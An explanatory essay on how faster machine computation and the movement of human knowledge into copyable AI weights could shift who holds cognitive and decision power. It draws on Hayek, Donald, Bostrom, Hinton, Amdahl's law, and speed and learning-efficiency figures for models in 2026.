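# Faster electronic computation and the distribution of cognitive power in a networked society

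## The argument and the ideas behind it

The distribution of cognitive power in a society describes who can get things known, decided and done through their own thinking or by directing other people and machines that think. For most of history, nearly all thinking happened in human brains. Brains signal slowly, nobody can copy one, and what one brain has learned reaches another mainly through language and practice. Digital computers run far faster, and a program that has learned something can run in identical copies on thousands of machines. Over the past four decades, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have explored what happens when knowledge moves to a new substrate, the physical material that holds it and carries out thinking. Many expect power over decisions to move with the knowledge.

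The argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Digital machines compute faster than brains.
2. Knowledge that people hold can move into those machines.
3. Whoever holds the machines then gains the capability that came with the knowledge.
4. The people, firms and programs that networks link together therefore coordinate differently, and different parties control them.

Most of the works behind the argument defend one or two of these claims and assume the rest, which is a reason to consider the claims separately. Any one of them can be false while the others are true. A fast processor helps little when the work has to wait for a motor, a sensor or a person's reply. Knowledge can be hard to transfer if its holder cannot put it into words and no record of behavior captures it. Owning the machine may bring no advantage if every rival runs the same model, or if the law reserves the decision for a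 licensed physician. A firm that runs many fast, well-informed programs might still buy, sell and sign contracts much as it did before.

The claims also depend on one another less than the word "therefore" implies. A slow database that lets head office read every branch's sales moves knowledge, and perhaps power, to head office without any race for speed. In stock trading, speed alone can be enough to give an advantage. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) describes how traders with the same information and similar strategies still profit from reaching the queue of orders first, and how human traders cannot compete with programs that react in milliseconds.

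### Hayek and the person on the spot

The claim that knowledge can move into machines conflicts with a well-known argument in economics. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have that information.

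Hayek's reason was the kind of knowledge involved. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", and no one has all of it. A shipper makes a living from knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle, and someone else knows of surplus stock that could fill a gap when supplies stop. Economists now call this dispersed knowledge. Much of it is useful only briefly, and only to someone in a position to act on it.

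Hayek gave two reasons for not sending all this knowledge to a central authority. The first was time. Economic problems arise from change, he argued, and even a highly mechanized plant depends on people making small adjustments every day in response to facts they did not have the day before. The second was that a central authority works from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality, although a particular decision may depend on exactly those differences. The planner must therefore find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

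For Hayek, which system works better depends on whether it is easier to put all the scattered knowledge at the disposal of one authority or to give each individual the extra information needed to fit in with everyone else. He had no doubt about the answer in 1945, but technology can change which is easier, and the later argument about machines builds on that possibility. Hayek also observed that society can use a person's local knowledge only by leaving the decision to that person or by securing "his active coöperation", so the knowledge gave its holder some leverage even when somebody else made the decision.

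A person making local decisions knows too little about the rest of the economy, and prices supply much of the missing information. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin fails. Tin becomes more expensive. Its users economize without knowing which happened, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become scarcer, and the adjustment spreads to whatever can replace them. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He thought the adjustments were imperfect and expected them to get worse as prices grew more rigid, but he stressed how little people need to know to act on what others know. In that sense, markets distributed cognitive work over a network long before computers existed.

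Later readers usually add that dispersed knowledge is partly tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. Hayek only hints at this in the 1945 essay, when he writes of knowledge that by its nature cannot enter into statistics. In *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, Kiesling bases an objection to the whole machine argument on this part of his thought. She was answering the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had wondered whether Hayek would have accepted central planning if planners' computing power improved enough. Kiesling thinks the question rests on a misreading of Hayek. In her view, the obstacle is that nobody can get inside another person's mind, and some of the relevant knowledge does not exist until that person faces a choice. For example, people asked out of the blue what they would pay for a can of sparkling water probably cannot say, but they find out when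 they see one for $1.49 after a five-mile walk on a hot day.

This objection seems right against a planner who wants to do without markets, since no amount of computing can retrieve a preference that has not yet formed. It is weaker against a company that keeps the market and records what each customer bought, where and at what price. Such a company learns the preference just after it forms, which may be soon enough to decide tomorrow's stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream to Hayek's example of surplus stock. A local shopkeeper might once have known more about both than any distant executive, but machine learning on detailed sales data can give the executive the advantage. It is much less clear whether the same is true of a skill that leaves no such record.

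Hayek's argument was mainly about where knowledge is located. In 1955 Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, formalized a limit on how well people can use that knowledge, under the name bounded rationality. People have too little attention and reasoning capacity to weigh everything relevant to a choice. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that even if every relevant fact in a medium-sized business reached headquarters, no human brain could analyze them all, so organizations divide decisions among many people.

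Moving knowledge and processing it are separate problems, and societies have solved them in different combinations. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational foundations of the human world* that the information for a collective decision almost always starts out scattered, while the computing can happen anywhere between one central office and the whole population. In an election, voters hold the information and a commission counts the votes. In an idealized free market, buyers and sellers work out the price by trading. The commission can manage the count because each voter has already reduced a great deal of opinion to a mark on a ballot. A center that could take in and process the opinions themselves would be a different sort of institution.

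### Memory outside the brain

People stored knowledge outside the brain long before they built computers. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, calls information stored outside an individual's brain external memory, and traces it back through writing, about 5,000 years old, to cave paintings made at least 30,000 years ago. In *The Digital Era*, the psychologist Merlin Donald treats this history as a change in where a society keeps its collective knowledge. Individuals once carried most of it in their own memories, and external media now hold the great bulk of it.

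Each step changed what different people could do. Writing helped the rulers of classical civilizations extend their control far beyond small kinship groups. Printing made identical copies cheap, so readers in distant cities could work from the same law or table of figures. Databases then let people search huge stores of records from a distance. Donald gives the example of the documentation of the Law of the Sea, which now far exceeds what any expert in the field can remember.

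Donald concludes that collective cognitive power belongs more to a society as a whole than to its individual members. The chief scientist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, need not have been born more intelligent than a counterpart in a hunter-gatherer society, but has enormous cognitive advantages because of the surrounding system. A society can therefore gain cognitive power while many of its members gain none or lose some. This worry goes back at least to a story by Plato, retold in *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development*, in which the god Amun warns the inventor of writing that learners will rely on written characters and stop using their memories.

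However, somebody still had to read the books and databases. The philosopher John Sutton, in *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, takes up Donald's distinction between engrams, the memory traces in a brain, and exograms, the symbols people store outside it. Exograms last longer, hold more and travel more easily. But the entries in a notebook stay separate and play no part in cognition until someone consults them. Engrams can blend with one another and, on the theory that models the mind as a network of simple connected units, constantly influence its processing.

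A trained AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that exist outside any brain and can be copied as easily as a text file. It also uses those weights to process information. Someone who buys a medical textbook still has to learn medicine or hire a person who has, whereas a good enough medical model can give its user a diagnosis directly. The latest step is new because the machine applies knowledge as well as storing it, so its owner no longer needs a human reader, who might have had views about how to use that knowledge.

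One can overstate the break. Hamilton and colleagues regard AI-assisted decision-making as only the latest expansion of an ability with a deep evolutionary history, and they note that writing already spared people from solving the same problem twice. Simple machines have also applied rules without a reader for centuries, as a governor does when it adjusts the speed of a steam engine. But a governor applies one rule to one engine, while an AI model can apply much of what people have written down to cases that nobody listed in advance. That difference in breadth seems large enough to support the argument.

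### How the idea developed

In an early attempt to apply Hayek's argument to computers, Miller and Drexler (1988) reached a conclusion nearly opposite to the one that is common now. They argued in *Markets and Computation* that computer systems were themselves becoming too complex for central planning, so more computing meant more need for markets. They proposed that programs should own, buy and sell resources such as processor time.

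The philosopher Nick Bostrom shifted attention from the organization of software to the advantages of digital minds. He added other advantages to raw speed in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Digital minds can be copied, the copies can share memories, and a group of copies can work toward one goal. The economist Robin Hanson then asked in *The Age of Em* (2016) what an economy of such minds would look like. His "ems" are computer emulations of scanned human brains. Most run much faster than people and reproduce by exact copying, yet they work most of the time for wages near subsistence, while humans live comfortably on the margins. If Hanson is right, a fast, skilled mind can still have very little bargaining power.

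Sandberg (2018) argued that the speed gap between a process and the people who are supposed to control it matters more than absolute speed, because nothing would change if everything sped up equally. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and pioneer of neural networks, gave a reason to think that copying matters as much as speed. Knowledge tied to the quirks of one piece of hardware is lost when that hardware fails, whereas thousands of identical digital agents can each study different data and pool what they learn.

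Brynjolfsson and Hitzig returned to Hayek's argument in 2025. They hold that AI codifies local, tacit knowledge, so others can store and copy it without the person who first had it. They also hold that AI lets a center process more information. In their model, both changes favor moving decision rights (the authority to choose how an asset is used) toward headquarters.

The argument's premise is AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Systems at the end of 2026 cannot do all of it, but they have come much closer. The strongest models work alone or in large teams as machine agents, programs that act to pursue goals. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures open for decades. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research.

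## How much faster machines compute, and what limits the gain

The claim that digital machines compute faster than brains usually rests on comparing their parts. In a passage of *Superintelligence* reproduced by AI Impacts, Bostrom puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 signals a second and the rate of a modern microprocessor at about 2 billion steps a second, which is ten million times faster. Signals can also travel faster in machines. Axons, the fibers that connect neurons, carry signals at 120 meters a second or less, while processors can communicate optically at the speed of light, about 300 million meters a second.

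Slow signals limit how large a brain can grow and still work as one unit. Suppose any two parts must exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. If signals travel at 120 meters a second, the parts can be at most 60 centimeters apart, so the brain must fit into about 0.11 cubic meters. An electronic system the size of a dwarf planet could meet the same condition.

These figures are for individual parts, but how quickly a whole system thinks also depends on how many parts work at once and how many steps each thought takes.

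### From fast parts to fast thinking

A brain makes up for slow neurons by using many of them at once. It has a little under 100 billion, and Bostrom estimates that anything it does in under a second takes not much more than a hundred sequential steps. Recognizing a friend's face must therefore take few steps, each involving huge numbers of neurons.

A single processor core performs one narrow step at a time. If 100 billion neurons each fired 200 times in a second, they would send 20 trillion signals. A 2 GHz core that handled one signal per step would need 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to process them. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average rate in the mammalian cortex much lower, at a few signals a second, which would cut the time to a few minutes. But the paper's figures also imply about a thousand connections per neuron, and a core that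 handled each connection separately would need more than a day. In all three cases, the core would take far longer than the brain's one second, even though its parts are ten million times faster.

AI chips catch up by working in parallel too, with thousands of arithmetic units on each chip. They need that many because AI models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and each token takes an enormous number of operations. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, according to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*. By the usual rule of one multiplication and one addition per weight, that comes to about 98 billion operations. A 2 GHz core doing one operation per step would take 49 seconds to produce a single token. The model writes 78 tokens a second because many arithmetic units share the work.

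Much larger speedups may be possible with other designs. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. It estimates that a mind could run 10,000 times faster than a person's even if each neural signal took a thousand transistor operations in sequence to reproduce. The estimate leaves out the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, but the supplement says it would be surprising if this took well over a thousand further steps in sequence.

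Sequential steps are the right thing to count here, and a thousand may well be enough. However, the speedup also requires enough hardware to do all of a brain's parallel work at every step. Today's chips reuse the same circuits for billions of weights, which they must repeatedly fetch from memory. The supplement presents its figure as a point about what physics permits, and the figure is more convincing as that than as a guide to current machines.

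### Doing one thing sooner and doing more things at once

Speed can mean serial speed, which is how fast a system completes steps that must follow one another, or throughput, which is how much work it completes per unit of time, counting work done in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one, although they could look up ten different facts at once.

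Even a small advantage in serial speed adds up. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, calculates that a mind 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking each year. Sotala also suggests that extra parallel capacity, even if it doesn't make a mind faster, could act like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought at once and consider more before making a decision.

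The recent growth of AI has been mostly growth in throughput. OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to many different models, processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025. In the last full week of November 2026 it processed 250 trillion, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). That is 46 times as many, and an average of more than 400 million tokens every second. The platform reaches this rate by handling vast numbers of requests at once, since no model writes a single text nearly that fast. The total exaggerates how much new thinking took place, because it also includes text that models read, and agents reread their own work dozens or even hundreds of times during a task.

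People can do very little thinking in parallel. Zheng and Meister point out that the senses work in parallel, while deliberate thought seems to be strictly serial. Someone who faces two tasks at once must finish one before starting the other, and a guest at a noisy party can follow only one conversation. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would be a powerful advantage. A program can do this by running a copy of itself for each move.

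### The slow pace of human behavior

Zheng and Meister also estimate that deliberate human activity carries only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Researchers get such a figure by working out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. In typing, for example, they count which key a person presses but not how hard.

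A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, which is 2 words or about 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on that predictability and slow down sharply when typing random characters.

Zheng and Meister checked whether the typist's fingers might be the bottleneck by looking at a competition in which people inspect a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder inspected the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, and inspection involves hardly any movement. Memory contests gave similar results, from about 5 bits a second for memorizing strings of ones and zeros to about 18 for a shuffled deck of cards. By contrast, the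 light-sensing cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

Zheng and Meister drew their evidence from existing work. Zheng told Caltech Magazine, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that she searched the past century's literature because she did not believe the result. The figure of 10 bits a second is best read as an order of magnitude, since their table includes 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Estimates for speech vary with the method. One study of 17 languages found about 39 bits a second, but Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, found about 13 in English conversation. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from roughly the previous half minute of talk, and more predictable words carry less information.

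The brain's processing rate may not be fixed either. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) studied tasks in which people continuously adjust their movements to what they see. Their proxy for this rate rose as the task became harder.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. According to the account of their objection in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement. That control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and, on this view, carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher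 bit rate", but he found the case for conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight".

The two sides are partly counting different things, as Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* using the cube example. A skilled solver chooses which face to turn only a few times a second, and Zheng and Meister count those choices. Gripping the cube, balancing the muscles and correcting by touch are fast and complicated, but they all serve a choice already made. The estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly people can read, explain and choose, but a poor one to how a robot compares with a plumber working under a sink.

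The rate in bits per second also measures only the output of thinking, not the amount of thinking behind it. A judge who spends a month choosing between two verdicts produces at most one bit, so a machine that outputs more bits per second than a judge has not necessarily done more thinking.

### How fast models work in late 2026

Leading models write far faster than people talk. *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 97 tokens a second and its Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 143. Some smaller models are much faster. In July 2026, *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, listed Mercury 2 as the fastest, at 939 tokens a second.

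A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes roughly 75 words a second, or 4,500 words a minute. That is about 28 times faster than the 160 words a minute that Zheng and Meister give as the recommended pace for a spoken presentation. The table gives the same conversion for four models.

| Model | Tokens per second | Words per second | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 78 | 59 | 22 |
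| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 73 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 143 | 107 | 40 |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 704 | 264 |

A model writes words about 30 times faster than a person speaks them, although the machine's steps are ten million times faster than a neuron's, because about 350,000 times as many steps pass for each word. A speaker spends 0.375 seconds on each word, enough time for a neuron at its peak rate to fire 75 times. A model writing 75 words a second spends about 13 milliseconds on each, during which a 2 GHz clock ticks about 27 million times.

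Writing speed also differs from the time a user waits for an answer, because many models first write out a long chain of reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore distinguishes the wait for the first token of any kind from the wait for the first token of the answer. Ganglani's *Streaming TTFT Benchmark* (2026) measured 290 milliseconds before the first token from Google's Gemini 4 Argon, about as long as a person takes to begin a quick reply. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second takes 100 seconds to begin its answer.

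Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* estimates the time for a task by dividing the number of tokens the model needs by its output speed, so a model can finish sooner by using fewer tokens. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of coding tasks. At the same output speed, it would finish writing in a third of the time.

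Whole tasks can still take a while. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models operate a computer. In simulations of the delays involved, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took roughly 75. At 100 tokens a second, a model could generate 240,000 tokens in 40 minutes, about the length of two novels.

### How much faster hardware could get

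Computers are still far from the physical limits that Sandberg describes. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this minimum is shorter for systems with more energy. A one-kilogram, one-liter computer could in principle perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, but the matter inside it would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang.

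The limit is much lower for ordinary matter. Above about 10^15 changes a second, each change involves more energy than the chemical bonds holding the device together, and the device starts to break up. This limit is still about 500,000 times the rate of a 2 GHz processor.

Very fast machines also have to be very small. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond. At the limit for ordinary matter, one computing step takes a millionth of a nanosecond, and light travels only 300 nanometers in that time, less than the length of most bacteria. Parts further apart than that could not exchange a signal within a single step.

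Sandberg also extrapolates past trends in operations per second per dollar. Even with curves that eventually level off, he finds a 95% probability of at least a further 100,000-fold improvement. His median is 20 orders of magnitude, so far beyond the data that it is hard to treat as a forecast. Cheaper operations are also not necessarily faster. Sotala observed in 2012 that gains in computing power were already coming increasingly from parallel hardware, which raises throughput but may leave serial speed unchanged.

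Better algorithms can shorten a job on the same hardware. The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, reduced the work for N data points from about N² steps to about N log N. For a million points, that means roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Such discoveries are hard to predict because, as Sandberg points out, predicting an insight is often as hard as having it.

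### Amdahl's law

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a job that consists of thinking. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the basic argument in 1967, and the formula now carries his name:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, s is how many times faster that part runs, and S is the speedup of the whole job. The denominator is the new running time as a fraction of the original. The unaffected part stays at 1 − p, and the improved part shrinks from p to p/s.

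Suppose a project takes ten hours, of which nine are thinking (p = 0.9) and one is waiting for a delivery. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000) cuts the nine hours to about 32 seconds, but the delivery still takes an hour. The whole project goes only about 9.9 times faster, and even an infinitely fast machine could not raise that above 10.

| Share affected (p) | Speedup if s = 10 | Speedup if s = 1,000 | Limit |
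|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If thinking takes up 90% of a job and waiting takes up the rest, making the thinking a thousand times faster instead of ten times faster does not even double the overall speedup. Cutting the wait from a tenth of the job to a hundredth would increase the speedup far more.

Amdahl was concerned with adding processors, which doesn't speed up work that has to happen in order. Sandberg compares summing 1,024 numbers with calculating the motion of three bodies under one another's gravity. One processor needs 1,023 additions to find the sum, but 512 processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. The motion has to be calculated step by step, because each position depends on the one before it. The longest chain of steps that must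 follow one another, called the critical path, sets the minimum time for a calculation, however many processors there are.

Amdahl's law is less discouraging in practice because people can use extra processors to solve bigger problems. The computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that they usually do. As Sotala explains, the parallel part of the work grows with the amount of data, while the serial part stays about the same. A weather service might use a faster computer to produce a more detailed forecast in the same time.

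People can also reorganize work so that less of it has to wait. For example, an engineer who can trust a simulation needs fewer physical prototypes. Zheng and Meister expect a similar change on the roads, which engineers have designed for drivers who process about 10 bits a second. They suggest that once people no longer drive, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits a second. Amdahl's law gives the gain for a fixed way of working, so the long-run benefit of fast machines depends a great deal on how quickly people and institutions can change the way they work.

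### Sensors, motors and distance

Some of the waiting is physical, and reorganization cannot remove it entirely. For example, sensors limit how fast a machine can gather information. Suppose a light sensor receives a million photons a second. If the machine reads it 1,000 times a second, each reading collects about 1,000 photons, with random variation of about 3%. At a million readings a second, each collects one photon on average, and many collect none. In Sandberg's words, the world is "dim and noisy" to fast sensors. However fast the machine computes between readings, it has little new information to process.

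Physical movement is slow as well. If a robot arm takes half a second to reach a part, a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would experience that as a wait of more than eight minutes. Smaller arms respond sooner, so Sandberg concludes that fast computation helps small systems with strong signals more than large ones with weak signals.

The benefit of speed often comes in jumps for the same reason. In Sandberg's examples from cars, a machine became useful once it was fast enough for its task, and further speed mattered less. An airbag controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash begins to decide whether to fire. Dedicated electronics could do that in the early 1970s, and faster chips have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Planning a route takes a person minutes, and computers matched that in the 1990s. Driving requires decisions within seconds, and Sandberg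 estimates that computers became fast enough for natural environments around 2006.

Distance imposes a delay that engineers can hardly reduce, because signals in optical fiber already travel at about 70% of the speed of light. In 0.1 seconds, a signal can cover at most about 21,000 kilometers, roughly the distance from London to Singapore and back. A person barely notices that delay, but to a mind running 1,000 times faster it would feel like 100 seconds. If a human colleague took ten seconds to reply, the wait would feel like nearly three hours.

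For the delay to feel like 0.1 seconds again, the fast mind would need a partner within about 10 kilometers of fiber. A mind running a million times faster would need one within about 10 meters. Very fast minds could therefore hold a quick conversation only with their neighbors, and a worldwide network would seem to them more like a postal service. Sandberg adds that network capacity has grown more slowly than computing power, so machines can produce data faster than they can send it. Both are reasons to keep data and the machines that use it in the same place.

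### Faster coding and finished software

Software is a useful example of these limits because AI models write code quickly and the product needs no factory. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of the time a team needs for each release of a program, and that AI makes the coding three times faster. The rest goes to things such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing it, and waiting for approval. If these take as long as before, then by Amdahl's law the team can produce only about 36% more releases. Even instant coding would raise the number by only about 67%.

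The size of the gain also depends on what the team counts. If managers ask for twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), developers could deliver them partly by dividing the same work into smaller pieces, and users would notice no difference.

Releases are closer to what users receive, but counting them can understate the gain if developers put more into each one. More releases may not lead to more use, since people have limited time to try new programs.

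The share of time spent waiting also differs greatly between fields, so a figure for software would not apply to the rest of the economy. Mathematics probably has one of the smallest shares, because a proof needs no customers, motors or deliveries, and a computer can check one written in a suitable formal language. Medicine has a much larger share. A machine might design a drug in an afternoon, but testing it can still require following patients for two years.

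## How knowledge moves from people into machines

A fast machine needs knowledge to work with, and today's AI models got most of theirs from people. People leave records of what they know and do, a company collects these records and uses them to train a model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. Most of the knowledge lost in this process is lost at the first step, because a model cannot learn from what people never recorded.

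### From records to weights

Some of the knowledge that moves into machines was already written down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of software that reads scanned pages, which has opened up vast archives and company records. The largest models also learn much of the factual and scientific content of what they read. AI picks up know-how from records of skilled people at work, such as transcripts, eye movements and data from vehicle fleets. It also finds patterns that no person knew, for example in protein structures or card fraud.

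A language model learns from text by predicting it one token at a time. Suppose a maintenance log reads "pump rattling after cold night, replaced valve", and the model gives "valve" a probability of 10% after "replaced". The usual measure of its error is the negative logarithm of that probability, which in base 2 is about 3.3 bits. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and training moves each weight a little in that direction. If the model later gives "valve" a probability of 20%, the error has fallen to 2.3 bits. After training on enough logs, the model's predictions reflect the fact that cold weather damages valves, even though nobody stated it explicitly.

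Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good work. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely.

This procedure works even when experts cannot state the rules they follow. Programmers used to write out a machine's rules themselves, so they could not program tasks that relied on this tacit knowledge. Economists call this problem Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Training needs only examples of situations and the expert's responses to them. A radiologist who marks tumors on thousands of scans, for instance, never has to explain what makes a shadow look wrong.

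The record a model learns from has to include whatever the expert was responding to. If a mechanic diagnoses engines partly by smell, but the log contains only the customer's complaint and the eventual repair, a model trained on that log cannot recover the missing step. It may find another clue that works nearly as well, or it may guess.

Copying the finished weights takes little time. At one byte each, the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 take up 1.6 terabytes. A network link that carries 100 billion bits a second could deliver them in about two minutes.

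### Why copies can pool what they learn

Hinton arrived at his argument about copying while considering a cheaper way to build AI. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need very precise manufacturing, but this lets the same model behave identically on different machines. Analog hardware could use much less power by exploiting the quirks of each device. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because what the device has learned dies with it.

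Brains are mortal in the sense that their knowledge cannot be copied into another brain before they die. The connection strengths in one person's brain suit that person's neurons and would be useless in a brain with different neurons and wiring. An older brain or analog computer can pass on its knowledge only by getting a younger one to imitate it, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

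Identical digital copies of a model can share what they learn more quickly. Each copy processes different data and calculates changes to its weights, then all the copies apply the average of those changes. Suppose three copies start with a certain weight at 0.50 and calculate changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average is +0.02, so all three set the weight to 0.52. Once they have done this for every weight, each copy has learned something from the other two copies' data. AI companies already train large models in roughly this way, by spreading the data over thousands of chips.

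Averaging works only if the copies start from the same weights and do not drift too far apart. Two networks trained separately from scratch may do the same job equally well but store information in different arrangements, so averaging them would combine unrelated weights. A company that runs a million copies of its own model can therefore pool what they learn, but it cannot merge its model with a rival's by averaging.

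In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies of a model with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they shared knowledge. According to Jason vs the Noise (2026), he estimates that a sentence of human language carries roughly 100 bits. That fits the estimate of about 1 bit per character of English, since a 20-word sentence has around 100 characters.

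If a sentence carries 100 bits, a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences. A speaker who produced one every five seconds, day and night, would need about 1,600 years. The same link that delivers DeepSeek's model in two minutes would carry a trillion bits in ten seconds.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because a society can function without its members passing on everything they know. A surgeon can use a scalpel without learning metallurgy, and one sentence in a textbook can reach a million readers. Still, the figure explains why a retiring expert cannot pass on the skills of a whole career in a month of meetings.

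### How much a machine learns from each experience

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, objected in *Mortal Komputation* (2023) that exchanging bits is not the same as gaining knowledge. If machines learn much less than people do from each experience, a fast connection between them may only make up for the difference.

If no two copies of a program learn the same thing, the total they learn is the number of copies, times the number of experiences each one has, times the amount each learns from one experience. Suppose 10,000 copies each have as many experiences as a person does, but learn only a ten-thousandth as much from each experience. Together they learn as much as one person, even if they exchange many trillions of bits.

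Language models seem to need far more examples than people. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as many. The difference in efficiency could still be very large, but this ratio exaggerates it, because Qwen3 learned over a hundred languages and dialects along with a great deal of programming and science, and because children also learn by looking and touching.

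Training a language model directly on a text can teach it little of what the text says. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model on short passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the passages. It answered 32.7% correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passages alone. When it also trained on its own restatements of each passage and the conclusions it drew from them, the score rose to 39.7%. Rewarding it for writing more useful restatements raised the score to 47%. These gains required the model to generate a lot of extra text, and learning new passages tended to damage what it had learned from earlier ones.

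Trial and error can be even less efficient. John Schulman points out in *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) that a model trained with standard reinforcement learning takes in only about one bit from each attempt. If the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning learns at most the answer to one yes-or-no question. A person who failed at the same task would usually notice where they went wrong. Developers can give the model more feedback by grading each step, but someone or something then has to do the grading.

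Most models also stop learning when their developers release them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told a conference in Shanghai that most machine learning today transfers existing human knowledge to "static, non-learning AI", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). He called for continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from its own experience, and doubted that training on human data could produce new knowledge. His doubt now looks too pessimistic, since models have proved conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. However, those models also learn by trial and error, which is closer to what Sutton wanted.

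Developers have found a partial substitute for continual learning in programs that keep notes. The newsletter issue *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations* explains how one such program, Hermes Agent, works. The model's weights stay fixed, but before each step the program assembles a prompt that includes its stored memory, information about the user, and the conversation so far. If the prompt gets too long for the model, the program has the model summarize the older messages. It can also draw on skill files, which are written instructions for particular tasks.

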